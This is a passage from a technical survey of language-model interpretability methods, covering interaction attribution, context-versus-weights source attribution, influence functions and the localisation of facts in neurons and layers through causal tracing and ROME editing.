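Decision trees depend on this hierarchical structure because they split on one word at a time. If no single word changes the average output, a tree has no good first split and may never find the combination that matters. Gradient-boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random sets of five words, where no smaller subset of these sets had any effect. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, but Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when the coefficients aren't sparse.

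Both hierarchy samples came from small models that classify reviews or compare images with text, so they provide little evidence about large generative models. More evidence for sparsity comes from separate research on two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction contributes when all of its words are present, and an OR interaction when at least one is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes most of the 2ⁿ possible interactions as negligible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, give a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input. They analyse only a selection of words from each prompt because the computation needed for exact extraction grows exponentially with the number of words.

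Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions between words while fine-tuning Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models on a specific task. Early in fine-tuning, the models lost many interactions that involved large numbers of words, had effects that largely cancelled out and rarely appeared in a second model. The remaining interactions mostly involved few words, and in most cases more than half of them also appeared in the second model. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared pairs of models and found 2 to 22 shared interactions per predicted token and 58 to 78 that weren't shared. The shared interactions again involved fewer words.

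Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe interactions that models don't share and that cancel each other out as noise-like. An interaction that occurs in only one model is still part of that model's behaviour, so leaving it out makes the explanation of that model less accurate. The label may be reasonable for someone who wants to know which patterns will generalise.

### A trolley problem without a dilemma

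Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from five people. GPT-4o mini had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", which is true here, but it answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a large interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

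*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) reports a test of the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports the interaction, because the researchers found it by masking words, not replacing them. However, the test used only one prompt. It also doesn't show that all four words matter together, because the paper gives no result for replacing "pulling" and "lever" alone.

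The four words are central to the original dilemma, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. Memorisation would explain the error, but the coefficients can't show that it happened. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct answered the same prompt correctly only 11.8% of the time, yet its interactions involved different words, including "you haven't yet" in the last sentence. Removing that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%.

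### Interactions between attention heads

The parts in the Fourier formula can also be components of the model. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random selections of heads, one selection at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so each group needed about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

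They then used the coefficients to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. Choosing heads with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than choosing them with LASSO at every level of pruning, and it also beat the best of 5,000 random selections. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* reports that the pruned models sometimes did better than the full model. With 111 questions, each answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small differences could be due to chance.

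In layers 1 to 3, the heads' contributions were largely separate. Interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, became more important in deeper layers. An additive score for each head is therefore a better summary of the early layers than of the late ones, at least for these questions. The coefficients show which heads the accuracy depends on, but not what information those heads move.

For some purposes, measuring interactions between heads is unnecessary. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for arithmetic word problems. An additive method with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. The comparison puts ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, since it had only a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used, but it suggests that an additive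 method can be enough to find a few heads with large effects.

The parts being masked can also be training examples, in which case each mask requires training a separate model. Butler and colleagues used existing results from 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on half of a set of 50,000 images.

### Correcting the proxy

ProxySPEX explains its decision trees, and those explanations apply to the language model only as far as the trees predict it well. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with a method called ProxySHAP. It splits each interaction score φ into two parts:

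φ(model) = φ(trees) + φ(model − trees)

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly, using a faster procedure that also works for deep trees. It estimates the second part from the trees' errors on the masks already tested. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression-based method. However, 32 of those datasets were tables, so the overall result depends only partly on language data.

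The correction is useful mainly for small inputs. Its variance can grow as nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of parts and k is the size of the largest set. For triples among 100 parts, that factor is 10,000. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 parts, or for budgets much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. On image captions with 60 to 72 parts, it made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. The uncorrected trees are therefore still the practical choice for long prompts.

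### Reading a list of interactions

A list of 200 coefficients may predict a model's output well but still be of little use to a person. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through interactions by hand is slow, and Butler and colleagues note that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Converting the coefficients into AND terms helps, but the same word can still appear in several overlapping sets whose coefficients have opposite signs.

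Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. They judge that SPEX partly meets three levels and does not address the other two, which are whether different users understand its results in the same way and whether anyone has used those results to make a prediction or change that later tests confirmed. Yu also co-authored *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX*.

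They also question a comparison with human judgments. For HotpotQA, annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three marked sentences. But the annotators didn't mark how the sentences combine, so their labels can confirm only that SPEX found relevant sentences, not that it described the relationship between them correctly.

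### What the coefficients describe

Even a complete and accurate set of coefficients describes only how the output changes when parts of the prompt are removed. A typical mask removes about half the parts, so a high R² doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for small deletions from the full prompt, which users often want to understand.

Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and leave the question of how the model computes with them to research on its internal mechanisms. Two networks would have identical coefficients if they gave the same outputs for all 128 masked versions of the Merkel prompt, even if one stored the link between Merkel and "German" in a single MLP layer and the other spread it over ten.

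## When the answer comes from the weights and not from the prompt

If a user adds the sentence "Merkel's mother tongue is German" before the running example, a removal-based method may score it near zero, because the model would have written "German" anyway. That score correctly reflects how little the sentence changes the output, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the sentence supports the answer. A lawyer checking a model's answer against a file of documents needs to know which passages support it, and might discard the best evidence because it scored low.

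Trinh and colleagues use existing terms for this distinction. Contributive attribution measures a source's effect on the output, while corroborative attribution checks whether the source supports the output, for example by stating or implying the same thing. Checking support requires only the source and the output, but a match between them doesn't prove that the model used the source.

### Scores before and after a model learns the passages

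Trinh and colleagues at Aalto University tested how attribution scores change when a model learns what its passages contain. They created 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and paired each with six passages. Three came from a collection they also used to fine-tune the models, and three came from a collection they held back from fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated the passages for relevance and joined them into one readable document.

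The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Without any passages, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models learned from the texts.

They then compared how each of four methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM measure how the probability of the response changes depending on which passages are present. TokenShapley compares the hidden states of the response with those of the passages. The table shows how closely the two rankings agree, from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on whether the top passage is the same.

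| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32 under the standard formula for this measure, so AttriBoT and TracLLM did little better than chance on the smaller models.

Trinh and colleagues count low agreement as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. That is fair if the scores are meant to measure support. If they measure the effect on the output, the ranking should change, because the fine-tuned model can answer without some of the passages. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since ContextCite draws random masks. Comparing two runs on the same model would show how much the scores vary by chance.

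After fine-tuning, the three methods based on the response's probability gave lower scores, as the Merkel example suggests. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but its rankings were hardly more stable than theirs.

Trinh and colleagues also measured whether the highest-ranked passages helped the original models answer correctly. Let A be the accuracy under each condition:

utility = [A(top passages only) − A(no passages)] / [A(all passages) − A(no passages)]

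removal impact = [A(all passages) − A(all but the top passages)] / [A(all passages) − A(no passages)]

The combined score is √(utility × removal impact). On Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top three passages provided the full benefit of the context (utility 1.00), but removing them lost less than half of it (removal impact 0.44) because the other three contained some of the same information. Their combined score was 0.66. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine comparisons, yet its rankings were among the least stable.

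### Turning scores into source labels

In a further test, Trinh and colleagues used each method's scores to guess whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts or from the held-back collection. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divided each positive score by the largest one to get a number c, and set negative scores to 0. They then calculated

w = p₀ · (1 − c)

where p₀ measures how well the model can produce the response without any passages. If c is at least as large as w, the label is "context"; otherwise it is "weights". With p₀ = 0.9, a passage needs a c of about 0.47 to count as context. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as context if it has at least an equal share of the total score, which is one sixth here.

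The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random labels. Changing the cut-off didn't help on the two smaller models, so the scores contained almost no usable information about where a passage came from.

This is a hard test for methods not designed to give such labels. Both rules treat a low score as a sign of stored knowledge, but an irrelevant passage also gets a low score. Trinh and colleagues also used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages and the original model got wrong. The fine-tuned model therefore needed none of the six passages, so removing one might have little effect whichever collection it came from, even though its label depends on the collection.

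Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for pretraining, the much longer training on general text that gives a model most of its knowledge. Trinh and colleagues chose it because the developers of these models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure what it contains. A model may store facts differently after three passes over a narrow set of texts than after training on years of web pages that mention Merkel. The held-back passages were new only to the fine-tuning, so the models may already have learned their content in pretraining. The study is good evidence that removal scores depend on what a model has learned, but the effect could be larger or smaller for facts learned in pretraining.

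### Tests that favour the methods they resemble

Researchers usually evaluate context attribution by removing passages, and Trinh and colleagues argue that this hides the problem. One common metric measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the highest-ranked passages are removed. For a single passage, this is the quantity leave-one-out calculates. Another metric, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well the attribution scores predict the response's probability under random masks, which ContextCite fits its surrogate to predict.

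ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score on all three main datasets and all three models, with scores from 0.77 to 0.97, so it accurately predicts the effect of removing text from the context. But these scores don't measure whether it identifies the sentences that support an answer. An attribution score near zero for the sentence about Merkel's mother tongue correctly predicts that removing the sentence won't affect the answer, even though the sentence supports it.

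The Aalto study's combined metric, which rewards useful top passages and stable rankings, put different methods first on the Qwen models than the older metrics did. However, the study's main tables report the two types of metric on different datasets, which may explain part of the change in order. Trinh and colleagues present their metric as a complement to the older ones.

### Reading the source from hidden states

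If removing text from the prompt can't identify the source of an answer, the model's internal activity might. Brink and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that use the model's hidden states and leave the model unchanged. To label the training examples, they needed prompts that left the model only one possible source for its answer.

They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, picked out names of people, places and other entities, and used three types of prompt to test whether the model could produce each name without the passage. If any prompt worked, they treated the name as known and had GPT-4o mini delete every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If none worked, they left the name in the passage for the model to read. Each passage ended with a cue, such as "The [description] is called", to prompt the model to produce the name.

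The probe combines the hidden states h₁ to h_L of all L layers with learned weights α, and converts the result into a probability:

P(source is the weights) = σ(u · (α₁h₁ + … + α_L h_L) + b)

Here u and b are learned too, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe relied mostly on the upper-middle layers. It reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 with hidden states from the end of the name, and 0.91 to 0.93 with hidden states from the first generated token. Without retraining, the probe was at least 94% accurate on two other sets of questions.

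In the training examples, though, every name that the model had to read was unfamiliar and appeared in the passage, while every name that it had to recall was familiar and absent from it. A probe could therefore score well by detecting familiarity, or whether the name was in the prompt, rather than the source.

Brink and colleagues ran three checks on the probe. When the answer was in both the model's weights and the passage, the probe labeled the source "context" 87.1% of the time. When the answer was in the weights and the passage was irrelevant, it labeled the source "weights" 92% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting more than whether a fact was familiar or a passage was present. The hardest check placed the correct answer, word for word, in an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex version's fell to 0.541, close to chance. The probe therefore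 seems to rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt.

For the prompt with the added sentence about Merkel, the probe would probably label the answer "context", even though leave-one-out finds almost no effect. Both results could be right, because the model may copy "German" from the sentence when it is there and recall it when it isn't. But when both sources are available, nobody has an independent record of which one the model used. The 87.1% figure describes the labels the probe assigned, and the probe's accuracy in such cases is unknown.

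A probe also shows only that a classifier can find information in the hidden states. To test whether later layers use it, researchers would have to change the hidden states along the probe's direction and see whether the model switches sources.

Still, the labels can be useful warnings. Brink and colleagues found that errors rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of its own knowledge, and by about 30% when it did not use a passage it needed. Each model requires its own probe, and the method works less well when the answer contains no clear name.

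### Making the sources disagree

Researchers can change the added sentence instead of deleting it. If the sentence says that Merkel's mother tongue is Polish and the model answers "Polish", the answer almost certainly came from the prompt.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran tests like this on 31 models. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the stored answer for 30% of the questions about capitals, 58% of those about official languages and 7% of those about company founders. Larger models relied on stored knowledge more often. Some of the low figures reflect missing knowledge rather than reliance on the prompt, since the older models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt.

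Rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the stored answer by 80 percentage points or more. In one model, placing 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 39 points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six models in which irrelevant text made models abandon their stored answer in over 60% of cases.

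Models also tend to rely on stored knowledge for facts they are confident about and on the prompt for less familiar ones, according to *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments with artificial training texts, models learned to use both sources well only when the documents repeated information, contained some inconsistencies and covered some facts far more often than others.

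Such conflicts show which source the model follows under a particular wording. They can't show what the model does with the true sentence about Merkel, because both sources then lead to "German". They are also rare in documents retrieved for real fact-checking, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

### Attention heads for context and for stored knowledge

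Some researchers have used these conflicts to look for attention heads that specialise in one source. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes memory heads, which push the model towards the stored answer, and in-context heads, which push it towards the answer in the prompt. Scaling the output of a single head could change which answer the model gave. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranks heads by a gradient-based score for each type of answer and labels the top 5% of each ranking as memory heads or in-context heads.

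Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, calculated how much each head contributed to an answer by tracing the answer's logit backwards through the network. They compared two conditions:

D(head) = average contribution when the model answers from a false passage − average contribution when it answers correctly with no passage

They called the 100 heads with the highest values in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest values parametric heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 100 heads of the relevant type reduced performance by 44% to 69%, depending on the test, while switching off random heads had little effect. The same heads also mattered on a second set of questions that hadn't been used to select them.

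To check what the parametric heads carry, the researchers recorded the heads' outputs on a prompt about one person and inserted them while the model answered a question about another. With outputs from a prompt about Albert Einstein, the model gave Mike Tyson's occupation as "physicist". Across many swaps, Llama gave details of the person in the recorded prompt 39% of the time, compared with 7% for random heads. These heads carry some stored facts to the answer, though most swaps failed.

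The two groups overlap in function. Switching off in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no passage, probably because some of them read the question. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that a component can contribute both stored and contextual information. Fouilhé and colleagues cite evidence that heads can switch roles after a slight change in the conflict.

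Which heads get a label also depends on how researchers define it. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compares "retrieval heads", which copy text from the prompt, with "contextual heads", which affect how much attention the model gives to relevant passages. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 20 heads of each type had only 5 in common.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a probe on the outputs of attention heads that copy answers from the prompt. It separated copied answers from recalled ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they trained it on false passages, where the prompt and the weights give different answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe works on a passage that repeats what the model already knows.

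### Answers that use both sources

Classifying an answer as coming from either the context or the weights is often too narrow. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes supportive cases, where both sources give the same answer, from conflicting cases, where they give different answers, and complementary cases, where the model needs both. For example, if a passage says only that Angela Merkel signed a treaty, and a user asks for the signatory's mother tongue, the model has to take the name from the passage and the language from its weights.

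Earlier work measured the balance between the sources along a single direction in the hidden states. Islam and colleagues show why one number isn't enough. If c is the contribution of the context and p that of the weights, a single direction gives

m = a · c + b · p

for some fixed a and b. With a = 1 and b = −1, m is 0 when both contributions are 3 and also when both are 0. An answer that uses both sources heavily looks the same as one that uses neither. Two separate directions, one for each source, avoid this problem.

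To find these directions, Islam and colleagues asked models the same questions with instructions to use only the passage, only their own knowledge, or both. They then swapped parts of the hidden states between runs and adjusted the directions until each swap produced the intended answer. The final answer aligned more with the context direction in conflicting cases and more with the stored-knowledge direction in supportive cases. Passages that human annotators marked as hallucinated also aligned more with the stored-knowledge direction.

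The result for supportive cases seems to contradict that of Brink and colleagues, whose probe mostly predicted "context" when either source was enough. But Brink and colleagues used passages that contained the answer word for word, whereas many of the supportive examples in the other study involve common sense. Neither method has a ground truth for such cases, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. The directions may also partly represent the instructions used to find them. Because Islam and colleagues report each contribution as a share of the total, their final scores again look the same for two strong contributions as for two weak ones.

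### Tracing an answer to the training data

Even if "German" clearly came from the weights, the question of which documents put it there remains. Influence functions estimate how leaving one document out of the training data would change a prediction, without retraining the model. For a training document z and a question with its answer q, the estimate is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on z. If the gradients for z and q point in similar directions, training on z also makes the answer in q more likely. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights affecting the loss far more than others.

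For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, applies a simplified correction and scales every gradient to the same length so that long documents with large gradients don't dominate the results. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and compared its answers with all 365 million training passages. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

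They traced 5,415 facts. To evaluate the results, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated or implied the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each top passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 84.5% | 0.83% |
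| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

An ordinary word search was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact, but TrackStar found documents that had more effect on the prediction. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

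Many of TrackStar's top passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, one passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. For a question about where an Ethiopian runner named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Other passages mentioned the answer often, which makes the model more likely to produce it in general. Some were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar selected more passages that stated the fact.

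The one-step test favours TrackStar for much the same reason that removal tests favour leave-one-out. A training step moves the weights along a document's gradient, so its effect on the answer depends on how well that gradient matches the question's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages by this match. The test also measures the effect of training the finished model on a document, which may be small if the model has already learned the fact. A thousand sentences about Merkel's nationality could have trained the model to answer "German" and still have almost no effect if it were trained on them again.

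### Retraining without the fact

A stronger test is to remove the relevant sentences and train again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both of the fact's entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common.

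The models often still gave the correct answer. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 well-covered facts, and only 261 of them disappeared after the removal. Some sentences may have escaped the filter because they used unusual names, but a model can also infer an answer from related facts or choose a common answer.

The researchers then tested three influence methods on the facts that disappeared, since the removed sentences had clearly mattered for those. At most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both entities, and only 26% did for the Wikipedia model. With one of the better methods, 66% of the top results mentioned only one entity. Some of these may have helped, as the removed text also included sentences with only one entity. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives more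 weight to a single name in a short sentence.

The same methods did much better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top results contained the relevant construction. Facts seem particularly difficult, although these models were far smaller than current ones.

A newer method, described in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), traces whole sentences that the model has written instead of a single answer supplied by a researcher. The method adjusts the model both towards and away from the sentence, and the paper reports better results than with one direction alone. But highly influential examples aren't necessarily useful training data. The keynote paper on parametric and contextual knowledge reports that fine-tuning on the most influential examples worked no better than on the same number of random ones, probably because the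 influential examples were too similar to one another.

Influence functions also make assumptions that don't hold for language models. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Retraining with the data in a different random order can also change the result, even if no document is removed. Leave-one-out has the same weakness with documents as with passages in a prompt. If thousands of web pages link Merkel to the German language, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so each has an influence near zero even though together they taught the model the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) offers a way to study this by fine-tuning models on invented facts and varying how many documents express each one.

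## Assigning a fact to particular neurons or layers

Researchers use influence functions to look for the texts that taught a model a fact. To look for where the network stores the fact, they score neurons and layers instead of words. Two procedures for doing this, from 2021 and 2022, became standard. Their results suggested that a fact such as Merkel's mother tongue might be stored in a few neurons or a narrow band of layers, where someone could find and change it, but later tests support a weaker claim.

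### Knowledge neurons

An MLP layer can work like a lookup table. Its first matrix computes the activations of several thousand neurons, and its second matrix holds one vector per neuron. The layer adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few of these neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks, and followed these steps for each fact:

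1. Write several prompts that ask for the same fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
2. Score every MLP neuron's effect on the correct answer's probability with Integrated Gradients, raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass this test for most of the wordings, to filter out those that respond to grammar or to particular words.

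Only one neuron's activation changes in the second step, so the score has a simple meaning. Apart from the error of using 20 steps, it equals

score(neuron) = P(answer, normal activation) − P(answer, activation set to 0)

This is leave-one-out applied to a neuron instead of a word.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.1 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off in the last step until the average was between two and five. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.5%. The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific, since two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons and two facts about different relations shared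 0.09.

These neurons clearly affected the answers. But a 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, so most of the probability remained without them.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that carry a fact while the model runs. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run. It compares three runs:

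- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally.
- In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens hides who or what the prompt is about.
- In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one position and one layer, and lets the later layers continue from there.

The effect of restoring the state at position i and layer ℓ is

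effect(i, ℓ) = P(answer, noise with h(i, ℓ) restored) − P(answer, noise)

Suppose the probability of "German" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 with noise on "Angela Merkel". If restoring the state at "Merkel" after layer 15 raises the probability to 0.45, that state has an effect of 0.35, half of the 0.70 that the noise removed. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer produces a map of these effects across the prompt.

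Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state to its original value recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest effect at layer 15 on the subject's last token. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

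"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) concludes that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact. The paper therefore links facts to a region of the network without assigning each fact its own location.

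To test this, they built an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It changes the second matrix W of one MLP layer so that k, a vector that represents the subject, now produces v, a vector that leads to a new answer:

W′ · k = v

### Influence, need, sufficiency and storage

Saying that a part of a model is "responsible" for an answer can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

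| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The part influences the answer | Changing it changes the answer's probability |
| The answer needs the part | Removing it makes the model lose the answer |
| The part is enough for the answer | Restoring it alone brings the answer back |
| The part stores the information | Its own weights supply a link between subject and answer that its input lacks |

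Neither the knowledge-neuron score nor causal tracing directly measures where a model stores a fact. The knowledge-neuron score measures how much a neuron influences the answer, and if zeroing the neuron destroys the answer, the neuron is also necessary for it. Causal tracing measures how well restoring one hidden state recovers the answer when the model can't identify the subject.

When the subject is a single token, restoring its vector before the first layer undoes the noise completely, so that vector is enough to bring back the answer. Yet the vector may only identify the subject, with later layers supplying the fact. Conversely, the answer may need an attention head that carries "German" from the "Merkel" position to the end of the prompt, even though the information came from somewhere else.

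Meng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by restoring a hidden state while holding the MLP layers at that position to their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Doing the same with the attention layers produced no such pattern. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to add something essential. This test gives better evidence of where a fact enters the computation than the map alone.

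### The best layer to edit

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should help choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, used ROME to write a false answer into each of those layers, and measured how far the false answer's probability rose towards 1.

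The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

This result could partly come from a lack of variation, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little for the tracing effect to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

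They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is compatible with the averages that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL, where ROME's edits carried over best to new wordings at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. The average best layers for tracing and editing can be close even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it.

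Traces of a single fact also vary with the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which describes a tool for exploring edits, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

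Traces of two prompts about Seattle's Space Needle pointed to different layers, 18 and 14. The cases are few and hand-picked, and Benz and colleagues note that the results tended to fall in a similar region. The results are consistent with middle layers mattering in general, but they are evidence against using a trace to assign a fact to one layer.

Benz and colleagues also changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7, but an edit at layer 17 worked. They then tracked how each answer emerged by converting the hidden state after every layer into scores for possible next tokens. In the original model, "South" first ranked highest at layer 42, while after the edit "Germany" already ranked highest at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer would probably have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. In this example,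 the edit seems to have added a strong new signal instead.

Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at its editing software's default layer. Given the results for GPT-J, skipping tracing probably does little harm.

### The same neurons for unrelated facts

If individual neurons store individual facts, different facts should involve different neurons. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) checked this in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh used Integrated Gradients to find the 20 highest-scoring of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the prompts had answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au".

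Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh attributes the average increase to these neurons pushing the model towards common words such as "the" and "in". Zeroing the neurons reduces competition for the answer that attention has already brought to the final position. On this account, the neurons strongly influence the answer but don't store it.

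The rise is surprising because a positive score under the original formula means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the answer's probability. Zeroing 20 such neurons could raise the probability only through their joint effect. Alternatively, the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores and so included neurons that lower the answer's probability. In either case, the top 20 is not a list of places where the fact is stored.

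Balogh's study is too narrow to refute the work on BERT, which found that unrelated facts shared almost no knowledge neurons. Balogh tested one small model on 20 prompts, and took a fixed number of neurons per prompt instead of filtering them across wordings. The last layer may also be unusual, because the answer has often formed by then. Balogh accepts Geva and colleagues' evidence that middle MLP layers promote correct attributes, and leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

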